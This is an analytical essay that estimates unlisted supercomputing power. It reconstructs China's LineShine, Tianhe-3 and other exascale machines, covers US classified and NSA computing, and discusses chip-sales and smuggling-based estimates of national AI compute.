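Han and colleagues also used Tecorigin, a Chinese machine with 512 nodes and a peak of 1.31 EF in 16-bit arithmetic. Ignoring the precision would make it look nearly as powerful as OceanLight.

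### LineShine as a test

LineShine is a rare test of this way of reconstructing a machine, because scientists described its hardware before the Top500 published a score. The fullest account came afterwards, in Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), which dates the start of development to 2023.

Each node has two LX2 processors. An LX2 has two pieces of silicon with 152 cores each, 32 gigabytes of very fast memory in the same package, and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory outside it. Lockwood works out that every core has a matrix unit that, in one cycle, multiplies each of eight numbers by each of eight others and adds the 64 products to running totals. These 64 multiplications and 64 additions make up the 128 operations per core per cycle that give the chip its 60.3 teraflops. The machine has more than 90 cabinets of 256 nodes each and drew 40 to 42 megawatts during the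 HPL run.

An early trace of it appeared in August 2025, when the authors of the combustion paper reported using a 256-node "LS pilot system" with LX2 chips. That is exactly one cabinet. Then, in April 2026, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gave the specifications of what it called the full machine: 20,480 nodes, each with two chips of 60.3 teraflops. An outsider could have calculated

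20,480 × 2 × 60.3 teraflops = 2.47 EF of peak, and at 80% efficiency 1.98 EF on HPL.

The official score in June was 2.198 EF, so the prediction would have been 10% too low. The chip speed and efficiency were right, but the paper had implied 40,960 chips and the HPL run used 45,360.

Assuming 80% makes the method look slightly more accurate than it was, because nobody outside the project knew the efficiency in April. The other four exascale machines on the Top500 have efficiencies from 51% to 82%. A careful forecaster would have used that range and predicted 1.26 to 2.03 EF. The actual score was above that range.

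*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) also calls 20,480 nodes a full-scale allocation, but it puts the entire system's peak at over 2.5 EF, which would take at least 20,730 nodes. This suggested that the machine was larger, and "full-scale" probably meant the most nodes that any user could get. By September, *CerebroSim* (2026), a brain simulation, gave 22,680 nodes, the number in the HPL run. The machine may be larger still, because Lockwood counted 184 half-cabinet frames in a diagram that LineShine's chief designer showed in June, enough for 23,552 nodes and a peak of 2.84 EF.

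The HPL score itself is consistent with the reported problem size and running time. Dongarra gives the number of equations as 37,647,359, and Lockwood gives the running time as 16,181 seconds. Solving n equations takes about two thirds of n³ operations, which works out to 2.198 EF over that time.

A chip count from an early paper on an unlisted machine is therefore best read as a minimum. OceanLight's count is less likely to be too low than LineShine's was, because papers spread over five years have reported about the same number.

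### Tianhe-3

The evidence for Tianhe-3 is much weaker. NUDT built it, as it did the earlier Tianhe machines. In 2021 Data Center Dynamics reported that it used Phytium processors and Matrix-2000+ accelerators, but those seem to have been from an early prototype. Later papers describe a single chip called the MT-3000, with 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores.

The designers put the chip's speed at 11.6 teraflops in FP64. The Next Platform, which tried to reconstruct the machine after a Chinese announcement in December 2023, concluded that this was an HPL result and raised the peak to 12.87. That looks like a mistake, because the designers later published a peak of nearly 12 petaflops for a prototype with 1,024 of the chips, which matches 11.6 teraflops per chip (11.88 petaflops in total). *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*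 (2026) also gives the prototype's peak as 12 petaflops, of which HPL reached 80%.

The number of chips is a bigger problem because the published figures are inconsistent. Han and colleagues describe Tianhe-3 as having a peak of 1.6 EF and more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000 chip of up to 11.5 teraflops. But 110,000 of these chips would provide only 1.27 EF. Reaching 1.6 EF would take 139,000 chips, a number unlikely to be described as "more than 110,000". Kahaner's figure of 1.7 EF would take about 147,000.

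The highest estimate, also from The Next Platform, is a peak of 2.05 EF and an HPL score of 1.57 EF, and it rests on a rumour. The site assumed 160,000 chips because that number reproduces the rumoured speeds, so its calculation isn't evidence for them. With the chip's peak corrected to 11.6 teraflops, 160,000 chips would have a peak of 1.86 EF. The rumoured HPL score is about 76.5% of the rumoured peak, almost exactly the same ratio as in Kahaner's figures, so somebody may have produced the rumour by scaling up Kahaner's numbers.

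Because Tianhe-3's peak performance is uncertain, it is unclear whether the machine reaches exascale (1 EF) on HPL. Its designers expected an HPL efficiency of around 75% for a system of 100 cabinets. At that rate, a peak of 1.6 EF would give 1.2 EF on HPL, but a peak of 1.27 EF would give only 0.95 EF.

A large run could resolve some of the uncertainty about Tianhe-3, as one did for OceanLight. Han and colleagues used at most 8,192 of Tianhe-3's nodes, about 7% of the total they give. Their paper shows that the machine exists and that civilian scientists can use it. They did not verify its full size but repeated a specification that contains an error somewhere.

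Sources also disagree about where Tianhe-3 is, even when reporting the same talk. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, relaying HPCwire's account of Kahaner's presentation, puts it in Tianjin, in the north. Tom's Hardware, citing Kahaner's organisation, puts it in Guangzhou, in the far south. Asia Times says Tianjin, though the same passage calls TaihuLight an exascale machine, which overstates its speed by a factor of eight.

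In December 2023, the supercomputing centre in Guangzhou unveiled a system called Tianhe Xingyi, which supported the view that Tianhe-3 was located there. The Next Platform concluded that Tianhe Xingyi was Tianhe-3 under another name and that it had been wrong to place the machine in Tianjin. Lockwood (2026), in *Tianhe-3*, also treats them as the same machine but wonders whether it might be in Shenzhen.

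Xingyi and Tianhe-3 are more likely to be two machines than one. The blog post *ICYMI China has apparently joined* (2023) reproduces the official notice from Xinhua, the state news agency, which claims only that Xingyi outperforms Tianhe-2. Press reports said it was twice as fast as Tianhe-2A, which would mean a peak of about 0.2 EF. The Next Platform suspected a translation error. Several of its readers disagreed, and one wrote that the Guangzhou machine was a version a tenth the size of the real Tianhe-3, which was far to the north. The dates also suggest two machines, since Kahaner had described Tianhe-3 as complete two years before Xingyi's unveiling. Tianjin is therefore the better guess for Tianhe-3's location.

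### The Sugon machine

The third machine may never have existed in the form people describe. In 2019 the Chinese government had three teams working on exascale designs: NUDT, NRCPC and the manufacturer Sugon. Sugon's machine was planned for the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen in 2022, with a speed of 2 EF and processors from its affiliate Hygon. Those processors depended on technology licensed from the American company AMD, and the 2019 blacklisting ended that arrangement. Qian Depei, a professor at Beihang University, said in 2021 that Sugon would switch to a newer Hygon processor and a Hygon accelerator. Kahaner doubted that it could do so soon.

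Two years later, after a workshop in Beijing, Dongarra said that three exascale machines might already be running. Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* took the third to be Sugon's, but noted that its processors were unknown and that nobody had entered work done on it for the Gordon Bell Prize. In a later article on China's 2024 ranking, Tom's Hardware reported Dongarra as saying there were at least three machines of 1.3 to 1.7 EF, plus a 2 EF Hygon machine. The 2 EF figure may not be a measurement, since 2 EF was also the planned speed.

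Shenzhen now has LineShine, which uses ARM processors and has no known connection with Sugon. Its development began in 2023, when the Sugon project was already late, so it may have replaced the Sugon machine. If so, the reported third machine either was cancelled or is somewhere else.

There is one good candidate. The April 2026 paper that described LineShine also reported results from a second system, the "China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer", or CNIS. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and an accelerator does 32.7 teraflops in FP64. That gives

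5,632 × 8 × 32.7 teraflops = 1.47 EF.

The paper doesn't name the maker or the site, but it contains clues to the maker. It describes the host processors as "64-bit CISC-based". The best-known chips of that type are Intel's and AMD's x86 processors, and Hygon makes x86 chips too. The software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's system for programming accelerators. Hygon's accelerators also derive from AMD's, and Han and colleagues compare the ones in ORISE, another Chinese supercomputer, to an AMD model. CNIS is therefore probably a Hygon machine, and Sugon is the most likely builder. However, it isn't the machine planned in 2019. Its host processors have 64 cores each, twice as many as ORISE's Hygon chips.

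No HPL score for CNIS is known. The three fastest accelerator-based machines on China's 2024 ranking reached only 51 to 53% of their peaks. CNIS would score about 0.77 EF at that efficiency and 0.97 EF at Frontier's 66%. It might therefore fall short of an exaflop on the Top500's test, but it looks stronger than LineShine for AI, with a 16-bit peak of 21 EF against about 11 for LineShine. The real machine may be larger if "full machine" means the same for CNIS as it did for LineShine in the same paper.

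### China's own Top 100

China's domestic ranking, which also left out the exascale machines in 2023 and 2024, fills few of these gaps. The Chinese Society of Computer Science, which publishes it, added no new systems at all in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. The combined speed of the 100 machines rose from 1.398 to 1.406 EF, little more than Tianhe-3 alone is supposed to reach. These were the leading entries in 2024, as Tom's Hardware lists them:

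| Rank | Owner | Processor type | Cores | Rmax (petaflops) | Rpeak (petaflops) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Server provider" | Heterogeneous many-core | 15,974,400 | 487.94 | 620 | 2023 |
| 2 | "Server provider" | CPU and GPU | 460,000 | 208.26 | 390 | 2022 |
| 3 | "Server provider" | CPU and GPU | 285,000 | 125.04 | 240 | 2021 |
| 4 | NRCPC (TaihuLight) | SW26010 | 10,649,600 | 93.02 | 125.4 | 2016 |
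| 5 | "Server provider" | CPU and GPU | 190,000 | 87.04 | 160 | 2021 |

The unnamed leader's core count strongly suggests that it uses the same Sunway chip as OceanLight. That chip has 390 cores, and 15,974,400 divided by 390 is exactly 40,960, the number of chips in TaihuLight. The Next Platform thought the new Sunway chip would fit the old one's sockets, so a machine with TaihuLight's layout and OceanLight's processor would be a natural design. A Chinese Sunway chip explains this machine's core count far better than the speculation, mentioned by Tom's Hardware, that the anonymous machines run on standard foreign parts obtained through grey channels.

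The match with OceanLight isn't exact. A peak of 620 petaflops works out at 15.1 teraflops per chip, 9% more than OceanLight's 13.8, so the chips would have to run at about 2.46 GHz, unless the people who compiled the figures rounded up generously. The core count is also a multiple of 1,536, the number of accelerator cores in Tianhe-3's MT-3000 chip, but the machine would then have 10,400 chips, each five times as fast as the actual MT-3000.

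If the leader is a Sunway machine, its HPL efficiency of 78.7% can be used to estimate OceanLight's score. The same efficiency would give OceanLight 1.17 EF, but OceanLight has 2.6 times as many chips to coordinate and would probably do slightly worse, which again suggests a score between 1.05 and 1.2 EF. A second large Sunway machine would also explain why some sources place OceanLight in Wuxi and others in Qingdao, although the ranking doesn't show where the leader is. The leader could even be a part of OceanLight that the compilers listed separately.

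Smaller machines were missing too. ORISE has 7,086 nodes and a peak of 200 petaflops, and Han and colleagues call it the most advanced GPU-based supercomputer in China. At the 51 to 53% efficiency of similar entries, it would reach about 104 petaflops and place fourth in the 2024 ranking, ahead of TaihuLight, but no entry has that peak performance. Perhaps the compilers listed it at a different size. According to Data Center Dynamics, HPCwire reported that Chinese owners provisionally submitted two machines to the Top500 in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, then withdrew them before publication. Either would have ranked first in the world at the time. Neither speed appears among the leading entries of the 2024 ranking, so by then the owners had dismantled those machines, absorbed them into larger ones or kept them off that list too.

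LineShine took first place in the 2026 edition of the Chinese ranking, which came out in Beijing on 15 November, the day before the new Top500. The Shenzhen centre said LineShine was 4.5 times as fast as the 2025 leader, according to Global Times (2026). Dividing LineShine's 2.198 exaflops by 4.5 gives 488 petaflops, so the anonymous machine from 2023 must still have been first in 2025, and the compilers had left out OceanLight and Tianhe-3 for a third year. LineShine joined both rankings after years in which the older machines appeared in neither, which suggests that whatever keeps those machines off the Top500 also applies to publication inside China.

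## What does the United States keep off the list, and what is known of it?

An American computer can do secret work and still appear on the Top500. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came second in both 2026 editions, and the US government uses it to develop and maintain nuclear weapons, as The Express Tribune notes. Livermore planned to connect it to a classified network in mid-March 2025 (Salem 2024, *Wrap up*). It stayed on the list after that date, and its score went up.

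El Capitan's entry listed 1.742 EF in FP64 and 11,039,616 cores in June 2025, and 1.809 EF and 11,340,000 cores a year later. Each of its chips counts as 252 cores (24 general-purpose cores and 228 graphics units), so the first run used 43,808 chips and the second used 45,000. Livermore evidently repeated the test on a slightly larger part of the machine. It may have run the second test before the move to the classified network, but it published the result afterwards.

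Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, made the same move. The laboratory announced the plan when it agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models on the machine. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, confirmed that Venado had changed networks earlier that year and that this had always been the plan (NNSA, 2025). Its new work includes studying how plutonium ages. In June 2026 TOP500 still ranked it 26th, at 98.5 petaflops.

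Venado's score on the list covers only part of the machine. According to NNSA, Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, which each combine a general-purpose processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 chips without accelerators. The listed core count corresponds to 2,360 Grace Hoppers, so the HPL run used 92% of the accelerators and none of the other chips.

Livermore followed a similar order with an earlier machine, Sequoia, which took first place in June 2012 and moved to classified work in 2013. In between, researchers ran unclassified problems on it and fixed its faults. A laboratory can easily run HPL during such a period and publish the score before the machine holds classified data. Livermore's smaller Lynx cluster ranked 277th in the same month that Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) reported that the cluster would handle some classified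 work.

The June 2026 list includes 35 machines that belong to the weapons laboratories, to Defense Department research centres or to American owners described only as "Government":

| Owner | Machines | Combined Rmax (petaflops, FP64) | Fastest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nuclear weapons laboratories | 21 | 2,329 | El Capitan, 1,809 |
| Defense Department research centres | 12 | 73 | Carpenter, 11.6 |
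| "Government", with no agency named | 2 | 16 | Roxy, 8.1 |

The nuclear weapons laboratories account for about an eighth of the list's total speed. Without El Capitan, they would still have 520 petaflops. The nuclear programme is therefore the best-documented part of American secret computing, and any computing power missing from the list belongs mostly to other agencies.

### What happened to the "classified" entries

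In its early years, the TOP500 list had a "Classified" segment for secret owners. TOP500 files the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, under that segment. Later entries used vaguer labels.

| Period | Label | American machines | Best known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems dated 1993 to 1996 | NSA, segment "Classified" | 7 | 30.4 gigaflops |
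| June 2001 | Government systems marked as classified | 30 | Not known |
| November 2005 to June 2012 | "Government Classified" | 7 | 81st place |
| Mid-2015 | "Government" | At least 2 | 12th place |
| June 2026 | "Government" | 2 | 224th place |

The NSA's fastest entry on the first list was a Connection Machine CM-5 with 512 processors, a large machine for its day. It scored about half as high as the list's leader, a CM-5 twice its size at Los Alamos. The combined score of the agency's other six machines barely matched that of its fastest. The NSA may not have run the test or submitted the results itself, since the manufacturers could have done both.

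The category also covered much slower computers. TOP500 has a "Classified" record for the US Naval Underwater Weapons Center, whose Cray X-MP ranked 471st in June 1993 at 0.4 gigaflops.

Classified entries were still common on the list in 2001. Daukantas's *85 U.S. federal supercomputers among world's top 500* counted 30 classified machines among the 85 that the US government owned, up from 17 six months earlier. Four of the top ten, including top-ranked ASCI White, simulated ageing nuclear weapons.

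The last entries with "classified" in the owner's name came from a single anonymous site. Its seven machines were all Hewlett-Packard clusters, according to TOP500's *Government Classified*. The fastest, at 67.1 teraflops, entered the list in 152nd place in June 2011, fell to 262nd and then 423rd, and had dropped off by the end of 2012. It dropped off because the minimum speed needed to make the list rose while its own speed stayed the same, and no successor appeared under that name.

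Three of the seven clusters used gigabit Ethernet, the kind of network found in ordinary offices. It is slow for HPL, which needs processors to exchange data constantly. The two 2008 machines with this network reached 55% of their theoretical peak, while the 2011 machine, which had a faster network, reached 78%. An owner who buys many processors and a cheap network probably wants to run many separate jobs rather than one big simulation.

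By 2015 the label was just "Government". When members of a supercomputing mailing list wondered what the most powerful secret cluster might be, they pointed to two identical Cray machines with that label, ranked 12th and 13th, at more than 3 petaflops each. Bisbal (2015), in *China aims for 100 PF*, guessed that the government could reveal these two, the "low-hanging fruit" of its classified systems, because much faster machines were already public.

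An identical pair of "Government" machines was still on the list in June 2025, at 3.577 petaflops each. Their supplier was HPE, which had since bought Cray, so they are almost certainly the same two. A year later they were gone, although they would still have ranked about 380th. A third "Government" machine, at 3.144 petaflops, also disappeared while it was still fast enough to qualify. All three were about a decade old, and their owners had most likely shut them down. Livermore's Sierra, whose 94.6 petaflops would have ranked 27th, left the list in the same year, presumably because El Capitan had taken over its work.

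That left two American machines with the label in June 2026, Roxy and PupMaya. Both use ordinary Intel processors and no accelerators. No owner on that list has "classified" in its name.

The word's disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems that secret machines were withdrawn, because they can appear under other labels. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list El Capitan under "Research", the same category as JUPITER Booster and Fugaku. The label "Government" doesn't necessarily indicate an intelligence agency either, since a South Korean and a Chinese machine also carry it. Anonymous entries are not unusual, and the June list has 46 American entries whose owner is described only as a "Software Company" of some kind. Since an intelligence agency could list its best machines anonymously, their absence is probably a choice.

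### Traces of unlisted machines

The most specific claim about a secret American supercomputer comes from a 2012 article in *Wired*, which Bisbal quotes. It reported that the NSA had built a machine in Building 5300 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was faster than Jaguar, the laboratory's public supercomputer. The source was an unnamed former senior intelligence official who had helped to oversee the programme and who said that the agency had "made a big breakthrough". The article described the machine as specialised for breaking codes, possibly including AES, the most widely used encryption standard.

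This is reasonable evidence of the machine's existence and purpose, but poor evidence of its size. The passage gives no speed and describes the machine only as likely similar to Jaguar. "Faster" may also mean faster at a particular code-breaking task.

The mention of AES needs particular care. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, which allows 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested 10^18 keys a second would need

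3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds,

or about 11 trillion years, to try them all. Faster hardware alone could not have broken properly used AES. Any real breakthrough must have involved a mathematical shortcut, a flaw in how people used the cipher, or something easier to guess, such as a password.

More evidence emerged in 2017, when journalists reported that New York University had accidentally left documents about a military code-breaking computer on a server open to the internet. The project, WindsorGreen, involved IBM and the Defense Department, and the machine was meant to succeed an earlier one called WindsorBlue. The documents were the project's working papers, so they are better evidence of its purpose than an anonymous recollection. They also show that the government was still paying for specialised code-breaking hardware after it could buy powerful general-purpose clusters.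 They do not show how many machines an agency eventually bought or what it runs today.

HPE announced in September 2021 that it would supply the NSA with high-performance computing as a service, for $2 billion over ten years. HPE builds and manages the equipment in a commercial data centre, and the agency pays to use it. The stated purposes were AI and the analysis of large volumes of data.

The HPE deal is worth roughly three times El Capitan's contract of about $600 million, but it also covers a decade of operation and a good deal of equipment for taking in and storing data, so it would not buy three such machines. HPE could also replace hardware during the contract, so the total may never correspond to one machine. The announcement is firm evidence that the NSA has large computing needs beyond Oak Ridge, but nobody could calculate an HPL score from it.

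The Defense Department's computing power is harder to judge because it has both open and secret systems. Its 12 named machines on the June list belong to research centres of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and together they reach 73 petaflops. A single machine at Eni, an Italian oil company, is nearly eight times as fast as all 12 combined. Their total may be low because the armed forces do much of their most demanding computing on unlisted systems, or because the research centres spread their money over many medium-sized machines. The 12 machines' speeds, which range from 2.8 to 11.6 petaflops, support the second explanation.

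Some of the department's classified computing is on the public record. In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory announced a classified supercomputing service at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, with machines that several programmes could share. The TOP500 is little help in identifying such systems. What appears to be its entry for the Army Research Laboratory lists machines such as Jean and Kay by name under "Government", without indicating whether either handles classified work.

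### Secret clouds and AI

US agencies increasingly rent classified computing from commercial cloud providers. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one service, and secret and top-secret regions are physically and electronically separate from public ones. Amazon opened its first top-secret region in 2014, after winning a CIA contract reportedly worth $600 million, and added a secret region in 2017. Microsoft and Oracle have also built classified regions. In 2022 the NSA awarded Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, five times the value of the NSA's deal with HPE.

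These regions began mainly as places to store, share and search data, but AI has given agencies a reason to want far more computing power. In 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies. Venado's move in 2025 gave the weapons laboratories newer OpenAI models on a machine whose size is public.

The largest announced expansion is Amazon's. In November 2025, the company said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Construction was due to begin in 2026. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts during its HPL run, so the planned capacity could power about 44 such machines. If Amazon filled it with machines that matched El Capitan's FP64 performance per watt, they would reach about 79 EF, four times the combined speed of the November 2026 list.

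That figure only indicates the plan's scale. The 1.3 gigawatts will have to power cooling and other equipment as well as processors. More importantly, the announcement covers top-secret, secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handle sensitive but unclassified government work, and Amazon did not say how it would divide the power among them. Amazon also described the investment as "up to" a stated sum, so it may spend less. Because construction starts in 2026, the project will add little working capacity that year. The plan is much better evidence of what American agencies may have around the end of the decade than of what they have now.

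### Would a secret machine come first?

In 2022, McIntosh-Smith judged that secret American machines would top the list, in remarks reproduced by Slashdot. Frontier had just taken first place, so a secret machine would have needed more than one exaflop in FP64 to beat it. Today it would need 2.2 exaflops to pass LineShine, which would take about 55,000 chips of the kind used in El Capitan.

The agencies' known entries give the claim limited support. The NSA's CM-5 was half as fast as the machine that led the first list. The two Cray machines of 2015 were each about a tenth as fast as Tianhe-2, the leader at the time. If Bisbal was right that the government reveals only its less sensitive machines, the hidden ones were faster, but by an unknown amount. A secret machine could plausibly have ranked in the upper part of the list at any time in its history. The claim that one would have ranked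 first is much stronger, and no public document confirms it for any year.

Another reason to doubt it is that much intelligence work needs little of the floating-point arithmetic that HPL measures. Trying encryption keys mostly requires operations on whole numbers and individual bits, and each trial is independent, so the processors hardly need to communicate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine with about 1,800 custom chips for under $250,000 to demonstrate the weakness of DES, an older encryption standard. The machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours without using floating-point arithmetic, and it could not have run HPL.

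Bisbal makes the same point with Anton, a computer that the research company D. E. Shaw built for one kind of scientific simulation. Anton runs those simulations extremely fast but can do nothing else. A code-breaking machine this specialized could be the best in the world at its task and still have no meaningful rank.

When a computer searches intercepted communications, its processors spend much of their time waiting for data from storage or following links between records. The Graph500 ranking tests this kind of work, and Sequoia led both it and the Top500 in 2012. But an agency that cared mainly about searching would spend its money on memory, storage and networks, which add much less to an HPL score than processors do.

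Rented computing can appear on the list. Microsoft has entered several of its cloud clusters, and the June list includes, in 190th place, a 9.95-petaflop cluster that the company Descartes Labs assembled from Amazon's servers. A customer can assemble such a cluster for one job and then return the servers. Classified cloud capacity may also be spread over distant sites, whose machines could not exchange data fast enough to run the benchmark well together. Adding up the sites' capacity would therefore overstate what any one of them could score.

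A security agency would most likely get a machine that could take first place by having an AI cluster, because AI chips can do some FP64 arithmetic even if the owner never needs it. Microsoft's Eagle scores about 39 teraflops per H100 chip. SoftBank's CHIE-4, which ranked 21st in June, has a core count that corresponds to 4,088 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. It scores only 33 teraflops per chip, although the B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, about 66,000 B200s in one place would outscore LineShine. With cooling, they would need around 130 megawatts, a tenth of Amazon's planned government capacity.

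The choice of chip could reverse that result. Nvidia removed most of the FP64 hardware from the B300, which has a peak of about 1.3 teraflops in that format. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts could power 650,000 B300s at 2 kilowatts each, but their combined FP64 peak would be about 0.8 EF, well short of first place. The owner could not make up the difference in software, because the Top500 bans imitating 64-bit arithmetic with integers.

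## How can national compute be estimated without a voluntary list?

Analysts can estimate a country's computing power without help from the owners of its machines by using AI chipmakers' reported revenue, customs records of chip shipments, and the large electricity and cooling needs of data centers. These estimates mostly count AI chips and leave out traditional supercomputers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which does about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

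| Method | Starting point | Result | Share of the real total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Revenue, prices, analysts' counts | World total, divided among owners | Large majority |
| Cluster reports | Announcements, papers, Top500 entries | List of machines by owner and country | 10 to 20% (early 2025) |
| Official and market-research totals | Figures from ministries and consultancies | One number for a country | Supposedly all |
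| Power and satellite images | Cooling equipment, permits, building work | Capacity of individual sites | About 44% (September 2026) |

### Chip sales

The broadest estimates start with the companies that design the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in its *AI Chip Sales* database. It estimates how many chips of each model a company has delivered, multiplies that number by the chip's peak 8-bit speed and divides the result by the H100's.

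The hard part is the number of chips, which the makers rarely publish. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how they work it out for each company. For AMD they begin with revenue. AMD said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and reports put the price of the main model at $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it would have shipped between

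$5 billion ÷ $15,000 = 333,000 chips and $5 billion ÷ $10,000 = 500,000 chips.

The full calculation splits each quarter's revenue among several chip models and repeats the division many times with different plausible prices. The researchers treat Nvidia's sales similarly. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, but buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom reports its AI revenue, so the researchers use that to estimate Google's spending and then divide by a modelled price. For Amazon, they start with a count of about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses, based partly on satellite images, and guess that this is half of the total. For Huawei, they combine other analysts' counts.

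In most of the resulting ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. Estimates differ more for Huawei, which matters most for China's total. Two analyst firms put its 2025 output at 700,000 and 805,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. You et al. settled on 800,000, worth 530,000 H100-equivalents, and suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely within China. If the department was right about the total, the estimate of China's legally acquired stock at the end of 2025 would fall by about a third. The database also leaves out smaller Chinese designers, such as Hygon, so it probably misses a larger share of China's capacity than of America's.

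Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which assumes that installation takes three months. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* as of November 2026. At that rate, the total sold would have reached about 40 million by around the end of September 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter.

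To divide the world's total among owners, Epoch AI also uses evidence from company accounts, capital spending and large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

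These shares are less certain than the world total. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the total, according to its *Changelog*. That is 5% of the world's stock, but almost as much computing power as Chinese companies had acquired legally.

Customs records offer another way to divide the total, by where chips end up instead of who owns them. On this measure, which includes chips that China makes itself, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts the American share at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China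 received 18% of the chips by number. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, so comparing chip counts would greatly overstate China's share of computing power.

A classified cluster built from commercial chips would be in the sales total, but nobody could identify it. The total from You and colleagues includes the roughly 45,000 AMD chips in El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons machine, which they can name only because its owner is open about it. An intelligence agency's own chips would fall under "Other". If the agency rented chips in a secret cloud region, they would count as Amazon's or Microsoft's. Custom code-breaking chips would not appear, and neither would the processors in China's Sunway and Tianhe machines, whose designers are not among the five companies.

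### Smuggled chips

American export controls have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. The smuggled chips are included in the world sales total because Nvidia originally sold them, but they are listed under the wrong country in an ownership table.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated this in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total: employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems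 to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. The researchers then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

The Chinese-side estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The central estimate was about 530,000 from the export side and about 700,000 from the Chinese side.

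The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because they share several cases and both depend heavily on guesses. The researchers assumed that anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling comes to light, so the same list of cases implies eight times as much smuggling at the lowest detection rate as at the highest. They also averaged the two estimates, which they acknowledge makes the final range narrower. The lower limit is firmer, though not proven. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million of the Supermicro servers, a fifth of the amount in the case, reached China.

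| Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The older estimates are lower mainly because they assume older chips. For the Chinese side, Epoch's researchers borrowed a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch's researchers assumed about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

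Trade statistics give some independent support. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't prove what the shipments contained. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found much less in shipping documents. It traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, but it searched six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named.

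Smuggling can raise China's share considerably without closing the gap with the United States. China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The low estimate gives a share of 7%, and the high estimate gives 14%.

### Reports of individual clusters

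*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began running between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a machine needed AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time, which by March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100s.

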